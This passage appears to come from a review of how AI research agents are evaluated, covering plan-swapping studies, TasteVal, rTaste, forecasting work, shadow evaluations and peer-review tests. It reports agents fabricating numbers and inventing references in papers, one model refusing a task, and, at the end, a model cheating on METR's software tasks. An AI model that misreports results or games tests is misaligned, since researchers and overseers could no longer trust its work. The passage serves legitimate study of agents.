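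The researchers used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, a larger and a smaller model from OpenAI. After an agent finished a task, a separate Astra session described the agent's method in a plan of about 500 words. The plan contained no code but gave every design choice, including settings the agent had found by trial and error. The other agent then had to implement the plan from scratch, departing from it only where it conflicted with the task.

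Each agent also had to write plans without seeing any data values, using only the task description, the machine's documentation and the layout of the files.

| Plan | Carried out by Luna | Carried out by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's, written on the data | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| Astra's, written on the data | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Luna's, written without data | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Astra's, written without data | 27.6 | 29.5 |

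The scores of 31.0 and 44.2 come from ordinary runs, in which each agent designed and built its own method. Writing the method down probably lowers the score only slightly, because Astra still scored 42.6 when it followed simplified versions of its own plans.

With plans written on the data, Astra's plan was worth

36.8 − 31.0 = 5.8 points to Luna, and

44.2 − 31.5 = 12.7 points to Astra.

Switching the implementer made a difference of 0.5 points with Luna's plans and 7.4 points with Astra's. The interaction, the difference between those two effects, is 6.9 points, more than half of the 13.2-point gap between the two agents working alone.

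The share of that gap explained by the plan therefore depends on whether the plan or the agent doing the work is swapped first. Giving Luna Astra's plan closes 44% of the gap. Having Astra carry out Luna's plan closes only 4%, which leaves 96% for the plan. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who ran only one of these swaps could conclude that the plan explains less than half of the gap or nearly all of it.

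The figure of 0.5 is also partly due to the instructions. Chen and colleagues told Astra to follow Luna's plan, so it couldn't use its own judgment to improve a weak design. Astra finished in a median of 12 minutes, compared with 42 when it worked alone, and its predictions were identical to Luna's in 16 of 44 informative cases. A short plan can thus closely determine the result, but these results don't show whether a strong agent would be stuck with a bad plan if it were free to change it.

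Plans written without data led to scores about 1.5 points higher when Astra wrote them, whichever agent carried them out. When the researchers repeated some of these runs, the difference for Luna rose to 3.8 points, so the two agents may have differed more than the first runs suggested.

Still, most of Astra's advantage appeared only once it could work with the data. Astra lost 14.7 points when it designed in advance, compared with 5.0 for Luna. Astra apparently learned more than Luna from testing its ideas, rather than starting with much better ones.

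Astra's plan recorded good decisions, but Astra had reached them by writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. An agent given the finished plan also gets what those experiments found, which complicates the distinction between choosing and executing. The same is true of any hint taken from a published paper, since its authors may have spent months discovering which version of their idea works.

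Some of the information in the plans was useful only within the benchmark. In one dataset, faults had been introduced into every air-handling unit on the same schedule, so a program could predict them from the time alone. Without this dataset and two others with similar shortcuts, plans written using the data still improve scores by 6.1 to 11.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on these three datasets.

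Astra and Luna probably share much of their training, which may explain why their advance plans were so similar. The study doesn't test whether plans transfer as well between models from different companies. Its tasks also reward fitting a model to a particular machine, which may require different judgment from inventing a new training method.

### Three ways a hint can mislead

A plan can include a method that the agent can't implement. Chen and colleagues gave Astra's plans to Qwen3.6, an open-weight model small enough to run on one workstation. With these plans, Qwen3.6 produced a working program in only 32% of runs, compared with 57% without a plan, and its average score fell from 12.6 to 9.3. Luna's plans, which were usually simpler, barely changed how often it produced a working program.

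The researchers describe the expected score as

expected score = probability of finishing × quality of the finished design.

If the chance of finishing falls from 57% to 32%, the finished designs have to score about 1.8 times as high (57 / 32) to keep the average score the same. On tasks that Qwen finished both with and without Astra's plan, the scores differed by only about one point. A lower score with a hint can therefore mean that the method was too difficult for the agent. Reporting the completion rate alongside the score makes this easier to detect.

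Agents can also ignore a hint. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra's plans to Luna as advice instead of instructions, the plans made little difference. The score doesn't show whether an agent ignored a hint or followed it without success, so someone has to look at the code. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely each agent's script resembled the human record and found that closer matches tended to recover more of the speed-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote fewer scripts that crashed than the other models, but it still recovered little of the speed-up, possibly because it wrote safe code that left out the faster method.

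The third problem is that a hint can stop an agent from finding something better. Astra's plans weren't always better than Luna's. On the six datasets where Luna had done better alone, following Astra lowered its score by an average of 13.3 points, while on the other 18 it gained 12.2. The *InnovatorBench* agent also stopped sooner on some tasks when it had the answer, working for 1.8 hours instead of 3.2 on building datasets.

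The time-series task in *ResearchGym* may be another example. An agent without a hint beat the published method on one measure with a different approach, while the agent with the hint produced no valid result. With only one hint run, the difference could easily be chance. A better test would let the agent develop its own method first, then show it the hint and let it submit whichever version did better on validation data.

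## Designing and ranking experiments when another agent writes the code

In the plan-swapping study, a good plan helped more when the agent could implement it well, which made it hard to score planning alone. Two studies from October 2026 avoid this problem by having the same coding agents implement every model's experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently a model can raise its score on a given problem. Kanke tested whether models can think of worthwhile small experiments and pick the best ones.

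### Models and experts with the same coder

In TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for either the model being tested or a human expert, without knowing which. The eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours in total. The model sees a validation score for each submission, but the final result comes from a hidden test set.

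Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience in the field of their task, some of them recently from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They paid each one to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the researchers couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The comparison favours the humans, because the expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, while a model's result is an average over six runs. But the humans were less used to the format. In the best human runs, a monitoring model rejected about 6 of 49 proposed experiments, compared with between about 1 in 48 and 1 in 24 for most recent models. Most of the rejected human descriptions left out something the coder needed. Rejections used no GPU time, so they probably didn't lower the baseline much.

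### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier divides the expert's GPU hours by the model's at the same score. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score and count the weaker run as having used all 40 hours. If the expert's run is weaker and the model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model's run is weaker and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. They average the multipliers across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so 2 and 0.5 average to 1.

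The comparison doesn't work for models much weaker than the expert, because every model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. Older models are therefore compared with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, and the results are converted into expert units. For example, if a reference model is twice as efficient as the experts, a model 1.5 times as efficient as the reference has a multiplier of 3.

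| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (baseline 0, expert 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the GPU time that the experts did. It was the only model in the standard scaffold whose whole interval was above 1. The intervals are wide because there were only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and results varied greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

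Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), and the fastest forecasts rely on this rate. Final scores double only every 14.6 months and show no clear acceleration.

A small gain in final score can correspond to a large compute multiplier because progress slows down during a run. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 16 hours and takes another 24 hours to reach 1.0. A model that scores 11% higher than the expert at every point in the run reaches 1.0 after 16 hours. Its final score is 11% better, but its compute multiplier is 40 / 16 = 2.5.

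As models approach the flat part of the expert's curve, small gains in score correspond to large savings in time, which may explain some of the acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all runs off earlier, the recent doubling time got longer, as would be expected if this explanation were right. However, with cut-offs of 10 hours or more, the doubling time stayed within the original interval.

The budget counts GPU hours but not the model's thinking or its price. The models look even better next to the experts on cost. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $282 on average, including the coder and the GPU, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

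### What the models did well and badly

The models got these results without inventing new methods. Claude Fable 5.0 classed 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, as tuned (an existing recipe with new settings), composed (existing components combined), modified (at least one component changed) or invented (at least one component not found in the literature). It classed none as invented, and found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

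But the experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The experts invented nothing either, so the result can't show that models are less inventive than people. This means the multiplier measures skill at tuning and combining known methods, which was enough to do well on these tasks.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the people with the strongest runs started by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated a run, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it almost never abandoned an idea partway through.

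Fable 5.1 reached a multiplier of 1.72 despite these habits, though the interval includes 1. The habits may matter more when real improvements are tiny. In Prime Intellect's August speedrun, the better models did repeat borderline results, perhaps because the rules required several seeds to claim a record.

Researchers often have no reliable score to work towards, so Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric on four tasks. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and gave them no access to the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had the metric throughout, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

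Without the metric, both models built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 5.0 without the metric was almost four times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with it. These results partly support the argument by Kirgis and colleagues that agents depend on a score to optimize, but they also suggest that newer models are better at building a substitute.

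Separating design from coding could also have hidden some of a model's ability, since a researcher may learn from seeing the code run. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when a separate agent wrote the code. This difference was too small for the experiment to detect, but the data are also consistent with a moderate advantage for either arrangement. The single agent trained about three times as many models but scored its work half as often.

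TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. Its tasks also run on one GPU and usually take less than ten minutes to score, so the models get feedback faster and more cheaply than most researchers do.

### Choosing among five experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke gave six models more freedom to choose what to study. The models read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that could show whether a research direction was worth a larger study. It did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies of itself.

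Before any experiment ran, the agent stated a measurable outcome for each one, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points. It then estimated the probability of each outcome and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol implemented every experiment with one GPU for up to 45 minutes. Running even the lowest-ranked experiments can reveal whether an agent undervalued some of its own ideas.

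The agents proposed 415 experiments, and all but three produced a result. Three language models audited the work, and two also searched the literature for similar experiments. Together, they judged 194 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. About three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models.

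Language-model reviewers judged that 73 of the 194 went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers in the field wouldn't have thought of. Only 5% of all experiments opened a new direction. Agents also tended to have the same ideas. One paper's appendix contained a correctness argument, and all eight sets of proposals from the larger models began with the same check of it.

The agent's first choice matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, its ranking did only 3 percentage points better than always choosing the experiment it had written first (95% interval −8 to 15). The study therefore provides no evidence that ranking helped, though it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

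The agents tended to write their most obvious experiment first. The first experiment appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of sets, compared with 35% for the fifth. The agents then ranked the experiments in roughly the order they had written them, putting the first one at the top in 47% of sets. Their top-ranked experiments were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

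The agents did better at forecasting outcomes. Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The agents averaged 0.192, while a forecaster who knew only how often such events occurred on the other papers would have scored 0.240.

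A fresh copy of the same model, given only the original paper and the written plans, forecast about as accurately as the agents that proposed the experiments. Those agents had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code, but this didn't measurably improve their forecasts. This may be because the plans had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so they already contained most of what the proposing agents knew.

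Forecasting whether an experiment will pass also differs from judging whether it is worth running. Four sets of proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors did more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three passed because they required a difference of 5 percentage points, but the fourth required 8 and failed.

Using models as judges is a serious limitation. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested and did all the implementation. The auditors caught eight of ten experiments with planted defects. But they agreed poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan, with pairwise agreement between 0.09 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

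The auditors had also seen the results, and they tended to prefer obvious experiments and those that came out as predicted. If the agents share these preferences, the 38% match makes their judgment look better than it is. No human researchers ranked their own ideas under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether people would have chosen better.

### Predicting results before running anything

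In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared models with people at predicting which of two methods from published papers had won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

Models without this training scored close to 50%, which is slightly better than it looks because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

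On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system was right 29 times (64.4%), and majority votes by five specialists were right 22 times (48.9%). Wen and colleagues also picked the best specialist on each topic, using results on the same questions, and those specialists were right 27 times. In this sample, the system therefore did clearly better than the typical specialist but got only two more pairs right than the best ones. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each answer, far less than they would before committing to a project.

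Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford group. It correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system works on new ideas.

Later models can, to some extent, pick the better of two candidate solutions without special training. In *AI Research Preference Models*, GPT-5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so between 65% and 67% of the time. An agent that could run small pilot experiments first was right 79% of the time with five minutes of testing and 84% with four hours.

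The same work measures how much a research agent gains from selecting better among candidates. Without better selection, the agent's average score on 20 tasks was 0.684. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have raised the average to 0.748. Ranking candidates by reasoning alone achieved 42% of that gain, for a score of 0.711, and ranking them after short pilots achieved 70%, for a score of 0.729.

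In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose and implement 288 changes to programs for eight Kaggle tasks, then asked five models to predict the new scores. Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. The real outcomes explained 49% of the variation in its predictions (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects.

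Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea with the highest prediction achieves a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That fraction is 0.70 for Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) and 0.36 for Kimi K3 (R² = 0.13). Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, so such a bias doesn't seem to explain poor rankings.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. They tested how well a model ranked new experiments in five settings, with and without records from the same setting. Including the records raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

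In one of these settings, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models. The weakest model with records had a slightly higher correlation (0.64) than the strongest without them (0.62). Records also helped one model much more than extra reasoning did. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

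Records from other settings also helped, but less, and they can mislead. For example, a change to an optimizer called Muon had usually improved results elsewhere, but it made them worse in a setting that already used Muon. A simple method that averaged the results of similar experiments predicted an improvement there, while a language model without records correctly predicted the harm.

### How an efficient designer can rank its ideas poorly

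TasteVal lets a model use the result of each experiment, even a badly chosen one, to choose the next. An Opus 5.5 run contained about 24 proposed experiments, so each used about 1.7 of the 40 GPU hours on average. One bad choice therefore uses about 4% of the budget. In Kanke's study, agents had to rank all five ideas before seeing any results. They did worse there, which isn't surprising given how much records from the same setting improved predictions in the work by Wang and colleagues.

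Efficiency also depends on how good the average idea is. The larger models in Kanke's study produced about three good experiments in five, so a random choice would be good about 60% of the time. A researcher with one good idea in five would have to identify it 60% of the time to do as well. A model that knows many reliable recipes can therefore work efficiently even if it can't tell its best idea from its second best.

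An agent's own ideas may also be too similar in quality to rank easily, because it usually considers only changes it expects to help. Bansal and colleagues asked equally often for changes that would improve the score and changes that would worsen it, which spread the outcomes widely.

Suppose prediction errors are as large as the real differences between ideas, which gives an R² of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the ideas differ by half as much while the errors stay the same size, R² falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The share of the possible gain that the model captures falls from 71% to 45%, even though its predictions are just as accurate.

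A model in TasteVal needs to find changes that raise a known score, whether obvious or surprising, while an experiment in Kanke's study has to teach people something. The obvious follow-up experiment is a reasonable first choice because it is likely to give a clear answer, but it may not be the most likely to lead to new research.

Agents in Kanke's study also had little reason to rank carefully, because they knew all five experiments would run. Proposing and running a set of five cost only about $15 for a single researcher. Ranking matters much more when one experiment takes days on many GPUs. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, letting them revise the plan after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

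## Whole projects on an open research question

In a whole project, an agent has no score to raise and no fixed list of experiments to rank. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026, are the most detailed test of agents on such projects so far.

### Two unpublished questions

The team worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't have looked up the findings or learned them in training. The researchers wrote down a central question from their paper without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and later graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

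The "Personas" question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by treating traits as directions in its weight space. The agent had to produce a method, check whether traits combine independently, and test whether they affect a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

The "TabPFN" question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The user gives such a model labelled examples along with new rows, and its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows come from different conditions than the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy really drops, without seeing the correct labels for the new rows, and explain why the approach suits this kind of model.

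Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs and full web access. A reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper could criticise drafts, as could three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened to patch a scaffold bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

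The agents did all the engineering. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, for example, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The authors still rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

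The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own more closely than the *IdeaTaste* results would suggest, so a lack of initial ideas doesn't explain these scores. The Personas paper got its highest mark for originality. Its reviewer, David Africa, objected mainly to the choice of experiments and to prose so heavily hedged that he struggled to tell what the agent had done.

### From 42 planned hours to five

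In trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too early. Kirgis and colleagues therefore barred them from writing the paper for the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods during about 42 hours of exploration, but exploration ended after five. The agent had tried one method, seen some basic positive results and ignored the other two.

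The agent tried to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained for, but dropped the claim when an early test found no such effect. Africa's review suggests that the test was at fault. The agent used only a few training texts, which it had either written by hand or generated with a model. Africa thought these texts were largely why it failed to produce the misbehaviour it was looking for, which is hard to produce anyway.

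With more than 100 hours left, the agent used its computing power to repeat the negative result on models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The result held across these models, but the runs couldn't show whether better training texts would have changed it. A researcher could have used the remaining time to build a better dataset and test the idea again.

Other early choices also caused problems. The agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could overstate the agent's control over the trait. According to Africa, the results didn't extend to a larger set of ten traits.

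When the reviewing subagent gave the draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran the experiments the subagent had asked for. One compared the agent's method with a rival that steers a model through its internal activations, giving both the same training budget. The agent's method did no better, which overturned the paper's main claim. The experiment was sound, and the agent reported the result honestly. After the extension, the agent committed to one new method, which failed in a nine-hour test. It finished with almost two-thirds of its money for model calls unspent.

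Execution worked throughout this run. The agent trained the models, ran a fair comparison and accepted an unwelcome result. But it showed poor judgment in choosing the data, traits and measure, and in not revisiting those choices after they caused problems.

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal signals could beat a general-purpose one, and spent the remaining days supporting that claim. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called the conclusion that no such signal could work a "proof by example" fallacy.

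Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis. This order works badly when the tests are weak. Suppose a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one failed test will discard 70% of its good ideas, starting with the most ambitious, and will end up with whichever modest claim happens to pass.

### How much two rejections can show

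Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. Before the runs, the twelve surveyed collaborators gave an agent a median 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If that estimate was right for each paper, both would have failed 0.7² = 49% of the time. The logs are more informative than the scores because they record the agents making similar mistakes on unrelated questions.

The graders weren't blind, which may have affected their scores. Africa added an aside, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". One member of the core team had also co-written the TabPFN paper. But the reviewing subagent, which had no competing paper, mostly returned "Weak Reject" too. Bias might therefore explain why the human scores were a point or two lower, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections. Both papers also ran over the page limit,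 which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the weak results. The new agent found a dataset with a real change in conditions, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But the new agent's experiments were still too small, and the team found no novel contribution in its paper.

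The Opus agents stopped with most of their money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale one up. Both show poor awareness of resources, but GPT-5.6 Sol was short of money by the end, which makes it harder to blame its small experiments on poor judgment alone.

After the trial runs, the team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, with limited success. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had done.

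No skilled researcher tried the same questions in six days, so the study can't show how far a person would have got. Kirgis and colleagues point to the unused budgets, and add that the agents had only one question from each paper to answer and that the reviewers criticized the choice of experiments, not the number. This evidence is a good answer to the claim that the agents needed more computing power. It is less convincing against the claim that they needed more time, since people may also need months to find out that their first approach is wrong.

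The results may not hold for newer models. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 at designing experiments. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, two of the team's leaders wrote that they also want the core team to include people who disagree with them.

### Rediscovering known findings

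A different scaffold produced much better results from models of the same generation. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took research questions from three papers that ICLR, another leading conference, had chosen for talks. Agents received the question and the materials for studying it, such as a trained model, but not the findings or web access. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts, and they then measured how many of these the agents found.

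Du and Chung's system, Station, has six agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop the agents from giving up too early. A supervising agent makes each of the others commit to a research proposal for a fixed period, and every 50 steps the agents must pause and consider whether a human researcher would find their work important.

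| Share of findings recovered | Station | Codex | The AI Scientist, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing agent | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The other systems had the same experiment time and ran the same models, though each used only one model at a time. Station's lead is therefore good evidence that a scaffold can limit agents' performance on open-ended work, although Station's developers ran the comparison themselves.

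Without the two new mechanisms, Station recovered 57.9% of the findings on the planning task. They therefore account for only about a third of its lead over the best alternative there:

(75.8 − 57.9) / (75.8 − 19.2) ≈ 0.32.

The rest could come from combining several models, from the shared papers or from some other part of the system. Du and Chung didn't test these separately.

Recovering known findings is also easier in some ways than doing new research, because people had already picked questions that led to excellent papers. The planning paper appeared in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data, although that wouldn't easily explain why the other systems did so much worse with the same models. Chung is also a coauthor of the planning paper.

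The agents' choices looked weaker when they moved away from the published findings. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 proposals that didn't overlap with it. The author gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and said they focused on minor details. A single author may prefer the questions in their own paper, but the experts in the shadow evaluations made the same kind of complaint.

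Station also did worst on the task that gave agents the most freedom. The memory paper explains how recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, retain and forget information. The agents often tried to improve the networks' memory rather than explain it, possibly because improvement has a clear score. Du and Chung call this the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching where the light is best.

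Du and Chung also ran Station once on each of two questions where there were no findings from an existing paper to recover. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for cats, from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The agents found that the trait transferred best when training used a medium-sized set of adjustable weights, which a human group also reported around the same time. They also found that when transfer failed with a large set, training only the model's early layers restored it, a finding Du and Chung believe is new.

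That is a real research contribution, but people picked the results worth reporting from the agents' output. The explanation may not be settled either, since Lawrence Feng argued in July 2026 that subliminal learning happens with sets of any size, given enough data and the right learning rate.

### Papers on topics the agents chose

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a field, such as computer vision or compiler optimisation, and had them find their own research questions. Three agents each wrote three papers per field in 13 fields, 117 in total, at an average cost of about $9 per paper. None of the papers met the standard of a top conference.

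| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer's score, from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Papers with numbers that don't match the experiments | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Most common kind of paper | New methods and empirical studies, 46% each | Empirical studies, 87% | New methods, 79% |

The AI reviewer in the table is the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which also commented on drafts in the shadow evaluations. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, so Claude Code's papers looked roughly as good as human submissions. Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review every paper with access to the code and logs. Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 and Codex's by 0.42, which cut Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09.

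Some of these failures have little to do with research judgment. An agent that reports numbers its experiments never produced is unreliable even if it chooses good problems. Codex rarely reported such numbers, but it often ran experiments too small to settle anything, many of them on one small dataset and one model. The same weakness appeared in the shadow evaluations, where budgets were less tight. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the GPU projects on a faster chip and concluded that computing power wasn't the bottleneck.

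The agents also wrote all their experiments in Python and shell scripts, even in operating-system research, where C is the more natural choice. This may be another sign that agents choose questions they can study easily, although a small budget would push people toward such questions too.

The same three agents wrote and reviewed the papers, so the verdict that none was good enough isn't independent. Two members of the team then checked each paper, mainly for whether the numbers and references were real, and left novelty to the AI reviewers. The models are also older than those in the shadow evaluations.

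### Peer review as a test

Ordinary peer review avoids several of these problems, because reviewers don't know which papers agents wrote and judge them by the same standard as papers written by people. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested The AI Scientist this way in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones.

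One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as planned, before a final decision. The other two papers did not reach that threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three typical submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

of the time. Passing once in three attempts therefore shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that its papers are usually as good as the human ones. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and thought that none was good enough for the main conference.

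People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop and that the code ran and did what the idea required. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But someone still had to pick out those three, and knowing which projects deserve to continue is part of research judgment.

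This kind of selection makes acceptances hard to interpret. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one into a conference. Lu and colleagues disclosed all three submissions and used only one venue, but a developer who reported only the successes could make a poor system look impressive.

A stronger acceptance came in 2025, when the company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, so the result is partly theirs.

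Peer review is also noisy. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Replacing human reviewers with AI ones saves money but makes acceptances less meaningful. Lu and colleagues report that a second human committee accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected, while their own automated reviewer accepted 52% of papers that ICLR had rejected in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found the same rate for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The samples differ, but both tools seem to accept far too many papers. In the shadow evaluations, the Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents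 gave this too much weight even though the other reviewers were much more critical.

Reviewers who see only the manuscript also can't tell whether the reported numbers came from real experiments. This is easier to check in shadow evaluations with public code and logs, and in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. Scientists set the conditions for success, and the agents submit their code and logs with the paper. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), nine agents produced 135 papers. Of these, 21 passed the checks on research integrity, but none passed all three sets of checks.

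GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, and a paper fails a set of checks if it fails any one of them. As in *EXP-Bench*, the low totals could therefore come from many small faults or from a few bad research decisions.

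## Is the gap real or produced by the measurements?

By mid-2026, agents did well on many tasks with a fixed score and badly on open-ended projects. Concluding from this that their judgment lags behind their execution takes three premises:

1. Scores on specified tasks measure execution.
2. Scores on open-ended projects measure judgment.
3. The two kinds of score can be compared.

Execution scores are often too high, and judgment scores may be too low. Either error would make the gap look wider than it is. Inflated execution scores would mean that agents are worse at engineering than they seem, while judgment scores that are too low would mean that they are better at research.

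### Execution scores can be too high

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The result depended on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

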